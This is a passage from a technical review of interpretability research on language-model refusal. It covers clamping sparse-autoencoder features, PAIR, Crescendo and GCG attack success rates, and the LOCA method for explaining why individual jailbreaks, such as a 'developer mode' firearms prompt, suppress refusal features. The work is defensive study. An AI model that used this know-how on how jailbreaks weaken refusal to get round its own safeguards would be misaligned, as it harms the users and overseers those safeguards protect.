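O'Brien and colleagues measured in unusual detail how the effect depends on strength. They clamped one refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini at six values and used PAIR to attack the model on five harmful goals. In PAIR, a second language model writes a jailbreak prompt and revises it using a judge's assessment of whether it worked. The table shows the average attack success rate, the rates for two of the goals, and the log-odds of the average, log(p/(1 − p)).

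| Clamp value | Average | Petrol bomb instructions | Misleading text on the gender pay gap | Log-odds of the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 96.9% | 72.7% | 2.37 |
| 2 | 91.1% | 96.1% | 72.7% | 2.33 |
| 4 | 86.9% | 96.1% | 53.9% | 1.89 |
| 6 | 82.0% | 88.3% | 48.4% | 1.52 |
| 8 | 70.3% | 85.9% | 33.6% | 0.86 |
| 10 | 41.1% | 45.3% | 10.2% | −0.36 |
| 12 | 10.0% | 6.3% | 0.8% | −2.20 |

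The first half of the range of patch strengths, up to 6, lowers the average success rate by 9 points, and the second half lowers it by 72. Some of this difference would appear even if each step changed the log-odds by the same amount, because the success rate would fall more slowly near 100% than around 50%. But the log-odds also fall by increasing amounts, from 0.04 in the first step to 1.84 in the last.

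Part of the flat start probably comes from the attack, because PAIR makes repeated attempts and needs only one to succeed. With five independent attempts, each with success rate q, the overall success rate would be 1 − (1 − q)⁵. That is 97% for q = 0.5, 67% for q = 0.2 and 10% for q = 0.02, so a patch could halve the success rate of each attempt and barely change the total. Real attempts aren't independent, but the pattern should be similar. The clamp may also contribute, because a value of 2 would lower the feature at any token where it was already higher. The average also combines goals that respond at different patch strengths, and most of the drop between 2 and 4 comes from the pay-gap text alone.

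Tuning on a curve like this is difficult. A researcher who tried only clamp values of 2, 4 and 6 might discard the feature as nearly useless. Extending the trend from those values in a straight line predicts that PAIR will succeed about 68% of the time at 12, but the actual rate is 10%. On the steep part of the curve, raising the clamp value by one lowers PAIR's success rate by about 15 points, so a small difference between the tuning prompts and the prompts the model receives in use can matter a lot. The steep part also occurs at different clamp values on different tests. On single prompts from WildGuard, most of the rise in refusals occurred by a clamp value of 10, whereas PAIR still succeeded 41% of the time at that value.

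The tuning prompts should therefore include the kind of attack the patch is meant to stop and be separate from the test prompts. O'Brien and colleagues searched for features on 250 prompts from the same WildGuard test set they later used to report refusal rates, which probably makes those rates somewhat optimistic. The PAIR results don't have this problem. The tuning set should also include harmless prompts and ordinary tasks, because the damage can rise just as steeply. Raising the patch strength from 10 to 12 lowered Phi-3 Mini's MMLU score from 58.6% to 36.0%.

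When curves start flat, it is also misleading to compare two features at one strength or to summarise either by a slope. *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents* (2026) fitted dose-response curves to steering effects and rejected a linear, proportional response. It recommends comparing curves horizontally, by how much more strength one needs to produce the same effect. Khan and colleagues' threshold measure is such a comparison, but their grid jumps from 5 to 10 to 20, so the higher thresholds are only approximate.

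### When the patch is too strong

An over-strong patch usually makes the model repeat itself, drift towards the feature's own subject, or produce text that doesn't answer the prompt. Khan and colleagues discard a reply if it has fewer than five tokens, if one token appears more than 15 times in a row, or if the unpatched model assigns its tokens an average log-probability below −5. At layer 20, this removed about 24% of the outputs. Dropping broken replies is better than scoring them as compliance, but it can inflate the refusal rate. If 100 prompts give 20 refusals and 24 broken replies, the rate is 20% of all prompts but 26% of the remaining replies.

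Such filters can miss drift because the text stays fluent. When O'Brien and colleagues clamped a philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini, the model wrote that Alan Turing had created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. Asked how to sabotage a neighbour's car brakes, it discussed sabotage as a critique of reason. The second reply is harmless, but it isn't a refusal, and automatic scoring doesn't always distinguish the two. With this feature clamped at 12, the classifier counted 30% of safe prompts as refused, compared with about 6% without a patch, most likely because it misclassified some of the philosophical digressions as refusals.

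A model's collapse can be even easier to mistake for safety. The next table shows what happened when O'Brien and colleagues raised the clamp value on one refusal feature in Llama 3.1 8B.

| Clamp value | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | MMLU accuracy | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 59.8% | 68.0% | 78.9% |
| 2 | 73.1% | 64.8% | 71.7% |
| 3 | 81.0% | 57.6% | 6.8% |
| 4 | 88.3% | 27.8% | 0.2% |
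| 6 | 91.4% | 3.7% | 0.9% |

A patch strength of 6 is the best setting judged by refusals alone, but the model's MMLU score there was below the 25% or so expected from random guessing, so it was mostly giving no valid answer. It may have been refusing exam questions, or it may have lost the ability to answer in the required form. The math score had already collapsed at 3, while MMLU still looked tolerable. Math is the better warning of damage because solving a problem takes a coherent chain of steps, while a multiple-choice question needs only one correct letter.

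Depending on the scoring, a model whose output has collapsed can appear either less safe or safer. *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports that in two Qwen 3 models, refusal of unsafe requests rose with strength, peaked at a coefficient of only 0.3 to 0.5, and then fell to nearly zero. The paper attributes the fall to disrupted reasoning, which suggests that the models had lost many other abilities along with the ability to refuse. Ding and colleagues saw misleading success in some rival methods, which lowered the rate of harmful answers by breaking the text.

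Researchers have tried to turn these signs into tuning rules. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) starts at a strength of 15 for each validation example, lowers it by one until the repetition stops, and then uses the average over all examples. Averaging is questionable because if repetition stops at 15 for one example and at 5 for another, the average of 10 is too strong for the second. A low percentile would be safer but would still miss drift. Morise instead takes the strongest effect among settings that keep a score for fluency and format above a fixed minimum, which catches more kinds of damage but requires a judge.

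### Predicting side effects before patching

Duan asks whether a feature's side effects are predictable without patching it. The study covers 300 features in each of four models: GPT-2 small, Pythia 70M, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B. To measure the side effects, Duan added one unit of each feature's decoder direction at the last token of passages from Wikipedia and computed two quantities. Let Δᵢ be the change in the next-token logits on passage i and Δ̄ the average change. Then:

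stability = average of |cos(Δᵢ, Δ̄)| over the passages

collateral = (number of later features that change by more than 0.05) / (size of the logit change)

A stable feature shifts the output in much the same direction across different texts. A feature with low collateral shifts the output while disturbing few other features. Duan then trained a linear regression to predict such measures from statistics that can be computed without patching, including how much the decoder direction overlaps with others, which features are active together, and how strongly the direction promotes particular tokens.

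These predictions were better than ones based only on how often a feature is active. The rank correlation with the measured values improved by 0.39 in GPT-2, 0.42 in Pythia, 0.19 in Gemma and 0.45 in Llama. To test the predictions in practice, Duan ranked features that the regression had not seen, then used new passages to patch those predicted to be cleanest and those predicted to be messiest, with 25 to 32 features in each group.

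| Model | Stability, clean group | Stability, messy group | Collateral, clean group | Collateral, messy group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 | 0.538 | 3.49 | 4.01 |
| Pythia 70M | 0.879 | 0.803 | 0.68 | 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.174 | 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 | 0.450 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.220 | 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 | 0.281 |

The gain in Llama is useful, with about a quarter less collateral for the same effect. The gain in Gemma is only 4%, and part of it may be because the clean group's patches differed slightly in the size of their effect. The low stability in both larger models is more worrying. Even the features predicted to be clean changed the output in quite different directions from one passage to the next.

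The best predictor also varied between models, so a researcher would have to patch a few hundred features in each model and fit the regression again. In GPT-2, the best predictor was how crowded the decoder directions were, and more crowded features caused more side effects. Khan and colleagues found that crowded features need less strength to raise refusal, so the features that are easiest to steer with may also cause the most side effects. However, Khan and colleagues did not measure side effects, and crowding was not the best predictor in the models used for refusal research.

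The method offers little guidance so far on choosing a strength. Duan assumes that later layers respond almost linearly to a small patch, and nearly all the tests used a strength of 1. When Duan varied the strength in GPT-2, the advantage in collateral effects held at 0.5 and 1 but weakened at 2. Refusal patches are often much larger than that, and none of the tests involved refusal.

### Strength from the distance between datasets

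Morise makes a more direct attempt to calculate a strength. The method starts from the distance between the model's present pattern of active features and a target pattern, each taken from a dataset, and estimates how a patch would change it. For a patch of size z to one feature, the estimate has the form:

change in distance = tz + ½qz²

The numbers t and q come from the SAE's weights and from how often its features are active in the two datasets. When q is positive, the distance is smallest at z = −t/q. For example, if t = −2 and q = 0.5, the best patch is 4, which lowers the distance by 4. A patch of 8 leaves the distance unchanged, and a larger patch increases it. For several features, t becomes a vector and q a matrix, which accounts for overlap between the features. Morise also estimates how far each added feature would push the model from a reference set of text, and excludes features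 that exceed a limit set by hand.

An experiment that patched a single token in Llama 3.1 8B supports the general shape. As the strength changed, the distance to the target followed a rough parabola at the patched layer and at four later ones. The distance was smallest at a similar strength in all five layers. If this holds more widely, researchers could detect an overshoot from the activations without having a judge read the replies.

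The formula does not yet determine the patch's strength because it contains an unknown constant for how sharply features switch on. Morise therefore uses the formula to choose the features and their relative sizes, then tries a series of overall coefficients. On Gemma 2 9B, these ran from −180 to 300 in steps of 30. The task was to make the model ask one of seven kinds of question, such as one about causes or alternatives. With patches at layer 31, 80% to 100% of the questions were of the intended kind, and the average score for fluency and format was at least 4.9 out of 5. These are the best results over all the coefficients tried, chosen on the same 200 topics used for scoring, so a coefficient chosen in advance would probably do somewhat worse.

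Morise also tested a simpler version on 100 jailbreak prompts. It keeps only the first term of the formula, so it can't predict an overshoot. With ten features and a coefficient of 2, Llama's average harmlessness score rose from 4.47 to 4.86 out of 5, and its fluency score rose from 4.76 to 4.99. The fluency score rules out a general collapse into broken text, but these results don't show whether the patch caused over-refusal, because a short stock refusal is also fluent and the test included no harmless prompts.

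## Explaining one prompt with the fewest patches

Morise's patches made Llama's answers to jailbreak prompts less harmful on average, but an average can't show why a particular jailbreak prompt worked. Kumar and Ahuja designed a method called LOCA to explain individual cases. Given a jailbreak prompt that has already drawn a harmful answer, LOCA looks for a few concept patches that make the model refuse.

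Kumar and Ahuja argue that earlier work explains all jailbreaks the same way, as weakening or strengthening one concept such as harmfulness. But different jailbreaks may act on different concepts, and wording that works for requests about violence may fail for requests about cyberattacks. They therefore want an explanation to be minimal, local and causal. "Minimal" means that it consists of few patches, so that a person can look at each one. "Local" means that it covers only one prompt. "Causal" means that applying the patches makes the model refuse the prompt.

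This sense of "causal" is fairly narrow, because LOCA patches in only one direction. To learn whether the same changes are enough to produce a harmful answer, researchers would have to copy the jailbreak's values into the plain request and see whether the model complies.

### How LOCA finds the patches

The comparison prompt, which the model refuses, is the same harmful request without the jailbreak wording. Both prompts contain the same request, so their activations should differ mostly because of the wording.

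The jailbreak prompt is usually much longer than the plain request, so LOCA assigns each of its tokens a partner in the plain request to copy a value from. The post-instruction tokens are identical in both prompts, so they are matched one to one. For the other tokens, random pairing worked surprisingly well, about as well as pairing tokens with similar activations. Kumar and Ahuja suspect that most tokens of the plain request carry much the same safety signal, though they think the result needs more investigation.

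LOCA tries to make the model's probabilities for the first token of its reply match those it gives after the plain request. The measure of the remaining gap is the KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical. At a chosen layer, the search goes as follows:

1. Run both prompts and save their activations.
2. For every token i of the jailbreak prompt and every SAE decoder direction v, estimate how much a patch there would change the KL divergence.
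3. Apply the patch with the largest predicted fall, replacing the reading along v with the partner token's reading.
4. Run the patched model, recalculate all the estimates and choose the next patch.
5. Stop after 20 patches.

The estimate in the second step is a form of attribution patching:

predicted change = (gᵢ·v) × ((h₂ − hᵢ)·v)

Here gᵢ is the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the activation hᵢ, and h₂ is the activation of the partner token. The first factor is the direction's influence at that token, and the second is how far the two prompts differ along the direction. For example, suppose raising one reading by 1 lowers the divergence by 0.4, and the plain request's reading is 1.5 higher. The predicted change is −0.4 × 1.5 = −0.6. A second direction with an influence of −2.0 but a difference of 0.1 gets −0.2, so LOCA chooses the first direction. Because LOCA copies every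 new value from the plain request, it can only restore readings that the jailbreak wording had changed.

Recalculating after every patch prevents LOCA from choosing patches that restore the same signal. Suppose two patches would each lower the divergence from 3 to 1 because both restore the same signal. A single ranking would put both at the top, although the second adds almost nothing after the first. After recalculation, the second patch's score drops and another takes its place. LOCA needs only about seven seconds to choose 20 patches, compared with two for methods that rank them once, and Kumar and Ahuja note that the program could stop as soon as the model refuses.

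The straight-line estimate had a correlation of 0.81 with the real effect across 28,000 patches in Llama 3.1 8B, 20 at each of seven layers for each of 200 jailbreaks. The errors were largest at layer 3, where a patch passes through the most computation before it affects the output.

### How many patches it takes

The test prompts come from a dataset of 10,800 jailbreak attempts using 35 methods, introduced in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* Kumar and Ahuja kept the pairs of plain request and jailbreak in which only the jailbreak succeeded, according to the HarmBench classifier, and drew 50 at random. They tested chat models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. For Llama they used SAEs trained on chat data, at every fourth layer from 3 to 27.

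LOCA restored refusal with six patches on average, while older methods often failed even after 20. In early layers, Llama needed six to eight patches and Gemma needed 12 to 16, and both needed fewer in later layers. The share of prompts on which refusal returned within 20 patches rose with depth and reached 100% at layer 7 in Llama and layer 17 in Gemma. The test used only 50 prompts, so the true failure rate at those layers could still be as high as about 6%.

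The averages also include the failures, and Kumar and Ahuja count each failure as 20 patches. If 45 prompts needed five patches each and five prompts never reached refusal, the average would be 6.5, although no prompt needed six or seven.

Kumar and Ahuja contrast these numbers with ordinary steering, which adds the refusal direction at every token of the prompt, often 50 to 200 tokens. LOCA changes fewer tokens, but it has to search again for each prompt, while a single refusal direction works on many prompts. Which explanation is simpler therefore depends on whether one counts edits or directions.

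The two older methods in the comparison are the gradient ranking from *Finding Features Causally Upstream of Refusal* and the first-token measure that Yeo and colleagues use. Kumar and Ahuja adapted both to choose patches for single tokens, but the adapted versions still average or sum the gradient over all tokens. On Gemma, LOCA did worse than the full method when it used the same averaging, and also when it ranked the patches only once. These results are good evidence for choosing patches token by token and for recalculating the ranking. They are weaker evidence about how well the older methods work in their original use, where researchers patch the chosen features at many tokens, and Yeo and colleagues do so throughout the reply.

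In these results, the patched model's reply counts as a refusal if its first token matches the first token of the model's reply to the plain request. The appendix shows how this test can fail. One jailbreak made the model begin with a stock refusal and then answer anyway. Another asked for writing exercises numbered in Roman numerals, so the harmful reply also started with "I". In these cases, the KL divergence is small before any patching, so LOCA has almost no difference to work with. For most types of jailbreak, the reply doesn't start with the same token as the refusal, but for the types where this does happen, it is common.

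To check whole replies, Kumar and Ahuja applied all 20 patches to 50 jailbreaks in Llama and scored the output with the HarmBench classifier. LOCA left fewer successful jailbreaks than the other two methods at every layer. This supports the first-token results, although the classifier would also count a broken reply as a failed jailbreak. They also noticed that the classifier sometimes labels successful jailbreaks as harmless.

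The choice of features matters a lot, as a failed attempt on another model shows. Wagle, Uddin and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of LLM Jailbreaks via Internal Attribution Graphs*, tried 30 jailbreak prompts on Llama 2 7B, and four succeeded. For each of the four, they zeroed the three features that had become most active compared with a harmless prompt, but this never restored refusal. They conclude that successful jailbreaks spread their effects over many features, which compensate for one another.

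That may be true, but the experiment is weak evidence for it. A method that works half the time has a 1 in 16 chance of failing four times in a row. Wagle and colleagues also chose features by how active they were rather than by their estimated effect on the reply, and they only removed features. If a jailbreak works partly by weakening a concept, as in the example below, removing more features can't restore that concept.

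### Two explanations of one jailbreak

Kumar and Ahuja work through one prompt in detail. It is about 670 tokens long, tells Llama to act in a special mode without its usual restrictions, and asks about obtaining firearms illegally. They ran LOCA on it separately at layers 11 and 3, and interpreted the features using the Neuronpedia passages that activate them.

| Layer | Token patched | Where the feature is most active | Change in reading | KL divergence after the patch |
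|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11 | "assistant", among the post-instruction tokens | The same token after harmful chat requests | +1.50 | 0.77 |
| 11 | A closing bracket and full stop in the request | After chat requests for code | −1.48 | 0.04 (refusal returns) |
| 3 | "fabric", from "fabricating" | Generic text, with no clear pattern | −0.79 | 4.03 |
| 3 | "assistant" | Text about newsletters, cookies and logging in | −0.39 | 2.71 |
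| 3 | The same bracket and full stop | Full stops in text about chemical companies | −0.87 | 0.99 |
| 3 | An earlier full stop | Full stops in text about chemical companies | −1.20 | 0.77 |
| 3 | The marker that ends the user's turn | The same marker after harmless chat questions | +0.70 | 0.40 (refusal returns) |

Kumar and Ahuja conclude from the layer 11 result that the jailbreak worked in two ways, by suppressing a concept tied to harmful requests and by making the prompt look like a harmless request for code. The evidence for the first is strong, since the feature's usual context, the patched token and the direction of the change are all consistent with it. The second is plausible for a prompt that mentions a developer mode. But LOCA applied that patch on top of the first, so the result doesn't show what the code concept does alone. Testing the second patch without the first would show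 that, and also whether the explanation needs both.

The bracket and full stop come about 30 tokens before the end of the request, so the post-instruction tokens are not the only useful place to patch. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) independently supports patching earlier tokens. It patches activations at the last token or at an earlier "refusal onset" token, and counts how often refusal returns. With a window of one or three tokens, the earlier location worked better. In one comparison, patching there restored refusal in over 60% of cases at best, compared with about 30% for the last token. With a window of six tokens, patching at the last token worked about as well, partly because the prompts were short and the two windows overlapped.

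At layer 3 the explanation is harder to believe. The first patch falls on an instruction to make something up if the model doesn't know the answer. Kumar and Ahuja take this as a sign that the model treats fabrication as harmless, but the patched feature has no clear pattern, so it can't support such a specific interpretation. The last patch strengthens a concept associated with harmless questions, yet the model then refuses. They admit that they probably misinterpreted that concept. They also describe interpreting Llama's early layers as slow and error-prone. They found Gemma harder to interpret than Llama, which they attribute to Llama's SAEs being trained on chat data.

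### A full stop in a text about chemical companies

Two of the five patches at layer 3 lower the feature for full stops in text about chemical companies. The first of them reduces the KL divergence from 2.71 to 0.99, a bigger drop than either of the next two patches produces. This is good evidence that changing the feature's activation at this token changes the model's output. It's much less clear that the feature's label explains why, since the prompt is about firearms.

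Kumar and Ahuja say the feature represents generally harmless text, and count it among the harmless concepts that the jailbreak strengthens. They could be right, since an early feature might mark the end of a dull factual sentence, and the passages with the highest activations might happen to be about chemical companies. But they settled on this interpretation after seeing what the patch did, and nearly any everyday subject would have fitted it, including newsletters and website cookies.

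When LOCA makes a patch, it copies a reading that includes contributions from overlapping features. The reading could therefore differ between the two prompts even if the chemical-company feature is inactive in both, and the label would then describe a feature that played no part.

The other possibility is that a full stop in the jailbreak is paired with an ordinary word in the plain request. The reading along a full-stop direction would then probably fall simply because the word isn't a full stop. The patch would make that token look less like punctuation, which has nothing to do with chemicals or harmlessness. This wouldn't explain why the change brings refusal back, but attention heads often treat punctuation differently from words, so the patch could plausibly alter the information later tokens receive from the request.

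Researchers could easily test both possibilities. They could look up the feature's activation in the two prompts and check which token supplied the copied value. They could also patch random directions at the same full stop by the same amount, or lower the same feature at full stops in other jailbreaks. The older methods' failure already shows that 20 arbitrary-looking patches usually aren't enough, but it doesn't test this feature. The layer 3 result shows where researchers can undo the jailbreak, but not what the jailbreak did there.

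### What jailbreaks change on average

Yeo and colleagues look for a pattern across many jailbreak prompts by measuring the same features in each. They use WildJailbreak, a synthetic dataset that includes harmful requests reworded to appear harmless. Both Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B answered 70% of these. The researchers then had GPT-4o rewrite each request to make its harmful purpose obvious, so they could compare the plain and disguised versions.

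Gemma refused only 38% of the rewritten requests and Llama 42%, and the analysis covers only the refused requests. For each pair of plain and rewritten requests, the researchers measured how much the disguise reduced the refusal features' activation, as a share of its level on the plain version. They did the same for the other features selected for each prompt, which they treat as harm features.

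| Model | Refusal features, jailbreak succeeded | Refusal features, jailbreak failed | Harm features, jailbreak succeeded | Harm features, jailbreak failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.73 | 0.18 | 0.49 | 0.30 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.05 |

In both models, the refusal features fell about four times as much when the jailbreak succeeded as when it failed. The harm features in Llama hardly changed, so a successful jailbreak seems to weaken refusal without hiding much of the harm. In Gemma, the harm features fell by about half, mostly on the post-instruction tokens. Yeo and colleagues suggest that rewording a harmful verb can also remove the word that normally activates a feature.

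These results come from measuring features without patching them, and the way the researchers selected the pairs would produce part of the pattern by itself. In every successful pair, the model refused one version and answered the other, so any feature that follows the decision to refuse would differ between them, whether or not it helped cause that decision. LOCA gives stronger evidence about cause because it changes a feature's value and checks how the model replies.

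The averages also hide large differences between prompts. In the four examples that Yeo and colleagues print, the refusal features fell by between 0.45 and 0.95. The smallest fall was for a request, set in an imaginary world, for an article recommending honey for babies under one. In another example, where the fall was 0.91, the disguised version asked for a tool to collect videos for analysis and left out that the collection was unauthorised. An average of 0.73 doesn't show which wording caused the fall in either case.

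A second experiment comes closer to explaining single prompts. The researchers left the harmful request unchanged, added a suffix that framed it as, for example, fiction or satire, and tracked the activation of the refusal features as the suffix grew one token at a time. Whole suffixes lowered this activation by 72% in Gemma and 35% in Llama, while patching the harm features without a suffix lowered it by 50% and 49%. In one Gemma example, most of the drop came with the word "fictional", after which patching the harm features had much less additional effect. The researchers infer that some suffix tokens affect refusal much as weakening the harm features does. But patching may have had less effect simply because little activation remained to remove. The most influential tokens in Llama were noisier and harder to interpret.

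Yeo and colleagues also trained a simple classifier on the refusal features, using only plain harmful and harmless requests, and compared it with one trained on the whole residual stream. On successful jailbreaks, the refusal-feature classifier scored 0.85 in Gemma and 0.66 in Llama, while the residual-stream classifier scored 0.52 and 0.03. The "correct" answer for a successful jailbreak was "harmless", matching how the model had treated it, so the result confirms that refusal features tend to be low when a jailbreak succeeds. The score of 0.03 means that the residual-stream classifier labelled 97% of Llama's successful jailbreaks as harmful. That would be useful for detecting jailbreaks, provided the classifier didn't also flag harmless prompts with similar wording.

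### Whether the smallest set is unique

LOCA doesn't guarantee the smallest set of patches because it adds the patch that looks best at each step and never removes one. Suppose refusal returns when the patches have a combined effect of at least 3.5. Patch A contributes 2 alone, and B and C contribute 1 each alone but 4 together. LOCA would start with A, then add B and C, and return all three, although B and C would have been enough.

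An exhaustive search isn't practical. With about 670 tokens and a dictionary of more than 125,000 features, the firearms prompt has over 80 million possible patches at one layer and about 3.5 quadrillion pairs of patches. Removing unnecessary patches from a set already found would take little compute. Researchers could drop each of the five patches at layer 3 in turn and see whether the model still refused. This would show whether every patch in the set is needed, although a different, smaller set might still exist.

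More than one set of patches may tie for the smallest. If refusal needs one signal plus either of two others, there are two equally small sets and no reason to call either the true explanation. The success of random pairing also suggests that the explanation may not be unique, because different partners supply different values to copy and refusal still returns about as easily. The case study gives two explanations for one prompt, one with two patches and one with five. They might describe the same process at different depths, with the changes at layer 3 causing those at layer 11. Researchers could test this by applying the five early patches and checking whether the two readings at layer 11 move towards their values in the plain request.

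The same problem arises in the opposite task of making a model comply. For each harmful prompt, Prakash and colleagues search for a minimal set of features whose removal stops the refusal. Their procedure tests features in random blocks of five, so its result depends partly on chance. They run it with three random seeds and keep only the features that all three runs select. This makes the result more stable, but it can discard features needed to stop the refusal. If one run finds A and B and another finds A and C, only A is kept, and removing A alone may not stop the refusal.

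Among the selected features, 1,656 of 2,538 in Gemma and 77 of 110 in Llama were inactive on the original prompts and apparently became active only after the researchers removed others. Whether such a feature belongs in a minimal set therefore depends on which other features are in the set. A single ranking of the features active on the original prompt would leave it out. LOCA recalculates repeatedly, so it can at least respond to changes caused by its earlier patches.

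### Whether the patches work on other prompts

A LOCA explanation usually can't transfer to another prompt unchanged. The patch on "assistant" has an obvious counterpart, because every prompt in the same chat template contains that token, but the patch on a bracket and full stop in the middle of the request has none. Researchers could reuse the concepts, but they would have to find new tokens for some of them and copy new values.

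The evidence on whether the concepts themselves carry over is mixed. *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?* trained classifiers on models' activations to predict whether a jailbreak would succeed. The classifiers were accurate on the kinds of attack they had been trained on, but carried over only to attacks in the same family. This supports explaining jailbreaks separately, or at least one family at a time. The per-prompt sets that Prakash and colleagues found in Gemma also varied widely, using 2,538 different features across 861 harmful prompts. Llama's sets used only 110, but the search there considered only ten features per layer, compared with up to 200 in Gemma. The selected features make up about half of Gemma's largest possible pool and over a third of Llama's, a much smaller difference than the one between the totals.

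Refusal features seem to carry over between prompts better than the rest. When Yeo and colleagues selected features separately for individual jailbreak prompts, the selections overlapped by more than 60% with the refusal features they had identified from plain harmful questions. Picking 20 of the 260 candidates in Gemma at random would include any given feature only 8% of the time, so chance would produce much less overlap. However, all the candidates had been chosen for closeness to the same refusal direction, which makes it more likely that the same ones will be selected again.

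Features chosen from many prompts can also work on new attacks. *Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* compares harmful requests with and without jailbreak wording, as LOCA does, but keeps the features that differ consistently across many pairs. Shifting these features made four models safer against 13 kinds of attack and reduced their usefulness about as much as rival defences did, or less. The advantage over steering with a dense vector was clearest on attacks that weren't used to select the features. So different jailbreaks must share some effects, even if the smallest set of patches for one prompt also includes changes that matter only for that prompt.

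## Evidence that strengthening features induces refusal

LOCA restores refusal on one prompt at a time by copying activations from a request that the model refuses. A developer who wants a safer model needs a patch that works on unseen requests. O'Brien and colleagues tried about the simplest patch possible, clamping a single feature of Phi-3 Mini at a high value on every token. They then measured the effect on harmful requests, harmless requests and exam questions. They first posted their results in 2024 and presented them at an ICML workshop in 2025.

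### One clamped feature in Phi-3 Mini

O'Brien and colleagues trained the SAE on the residual stream after the sixth of the model's 32 layers. The training data was mostly web text, with some real conversations and jailbreak prompts, all formatted with the model's chat template. They chose layer 6 because the SAE's training loss was much lower there than at the other layers they tried. Layer 6 is earlier than the layers where other groups find the best refusal direction, and it leaves 26 layers in which the patch can take effect.

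Their main test set is WildGuard, in which both safe and unsafe prompts often use role-play or a hypothetical scenario. They also used XSTest, which includes safe questions that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. The table compares the main refusal feature with a milder one from the same SAE and with two methods that don't use an SAE. One is a system prompt that tells the model to be responsible and to refuse users who keep insisting. The other, attention steering, makes 64 of the model's attention heads give that system prompt more weight.

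| Method | Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe WildGuard prompts refused | Safe XSTest prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58.3% | 6.0% | 21.6% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| Main feature at 10 | 90.7% | 40.6% | 36.4% | 58.6% | 70.0% |
| Main feature at 12 | 96.0% | 68.4% | 45.6% | 36.0% | 35.6% |
| Milder feature at 12 | 79.1% | 19.5% | 34.4% | 57.5% | 76.9% |
| Both features at 12 | 98.8% | 90.3% | 69.6% | 26.0% | 8.3% |
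| System prompt | 69.5% | 18.1% | 55.2% | 68.0% | 83.5% |
| Attention steering | 91.6% | 56.4% | 71.5% | 56.3% | 69.1% |

The patch clearly induces refusal, but it also causes many refusals of safe prompts, and this tradeoff gets worse as the patch gets stronger. Raising the strength from 10 to 12 increases the refusal rate by 5 percentage points on unsafe prompts and 28 on safe ones.

Refusal rates on safe and unsafe prompts start so far apart that log-odds show more clearly than percentages whether the patch helps the model distinguish them. With the main feature clamped at 10, the log-odds of refusing rise by 1.9 on unsafe prompts and 2.4 on safe ones. At 12, they rise by 2.8 and 3.5. The patch therefore makes the model more likely to refuse both kinds of prompt, with a slightly larger increase in log-odds on safe ones. One would expect this from a clamp, which erases any information the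 feature carried about the request.

The milder feature appears to offer a better trade-off mostly because its effect is weaker. It follows the same pattern as the main feature, raising the log-odds of refusal by 1.0 on unsafe prompts and 1.3 on safe ones. It also lowers MMLU as much as the main feature does at 10, with a much smaller gain in refusals, although it lowers GSM8K less.

The rise in refusals depends on which feature is clamped, not only on the size of the patch. The SAE's decoder directions all have the same length, so clamping any inactive feature at 12 moves the activation the same distance. But when each of the 52 shortlisted features was clamped at 12 by itself, 39 left the refusal rate on unsafe prompts below the unpatched model's 57.5%, most of them by only a few points.

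### Attacks over several turns

A conversation is a harder test of refusal than a single prompt. In an attack called Crescendo, a second language model starts with innocent questions about a subject, such as its history, and gradually moves towards a harmful request. If the target refuses, the attacker goes back to an earlier point and tries a different approach. O'Brien and colleagues used GPT-4o as the attacker, with up to ten turns per conversation, and ran roughly 100 conversations for each of five harmful goals that Phi-3 Mini refuses when asked directly.

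Crescendo succeeded in 55.9% of conversations without a patch, 42.7% with the main feature clamped at 10, and 32.6% at 12. The effect varied a lot between goals. At 12, the success rate fell from 87.6% to 45.5% for petrol bomb instructions, but only from 21.9% to 17.2% for misinformation about vaccines, where there was less to prevent. At 10, it rose slightly for one goal, but this could easily be due to chance.

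Even when a model refuses 96% of unsafe single prompts, the attack can thus still succeed in a third of these conversations, partly because the attacker gets several attempts and most of the early questions are harmless. PAIR also makes repeated attempts but succeeded only 10% of the time at the same clamp value, so gradual escalation seems harder to stop than rewording.

The comparison with the system prompt is much less certain. In the main results, the system prompt reduced Crescendo's success rate to 29.4%, lower than either clamp did. In an appendix, the success rate is 71.2% with what appears to be the same system prompt. The two sets of results have identical single-prompt refusal rates, but Crescendo's success rate for malware instructions is 7.8% in one and 100% in the other. O'Brien and colleagues say the difference points to the difficulty of using a language model as the judge.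 With about 500 conversations, sampling error is only about two points, so it can't explain a gap of 42. Since repeating one method can change its result this much, a difference of 10 or 20 points between methods on this attack doesn't mean much.

### Suffix attacks and small clamp values

In the study's least disruptive intervention, O'Brien and colleagues clamped the main and milder features together at low values of 4 to 6. They tested the patched model against GCG, an algorithm that searches for a string of tokens to add to a harmful request so that the model starts its answer with a word like "Sure". They used some suffixes that GCG had optimised against Phi-3 Mini and others optimised against older Llama 2 and Vicuna models.

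| Clamp value, both features | Suffixes made for Phi-3 Mini | Suffixes made for other models | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.8% | 25.9% | 68.8% | 82.5% |
| 4 | 13.0% | 6.9% | 65.8% | 84.5% |
| 5 | 8.0% | 4.1% | 64.2% | 83.7% |
| 6 | 3.3% | 1.5% | 61.7% | 81.7% |

When set to 4, the patch stops about three-quarters of the successful attacks and lowers the MMLU score by three points. The researchers think attack suffixes work by suppressing refusal features, which clamping those features prevents. This is consistent with Yeo and colleagues, who found that suffixes lower the activation of refusal features in Gemma and Llama.

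However, the suffixes were easy to disrupt. GCG had optimised them token by token against models without the patch, and Saiyed and colleagues found that just replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction disables most such suffixes. Clamping two features unrelated to refusal might also have stopped many of them. A stricter test would let GCG optimise its suffixes against the patched model. O'Brien and colleagues also don't report over-refusal rates for this setting, so the evidence of little harm covers only exam scores.

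### Where the loss of accuracy comes from

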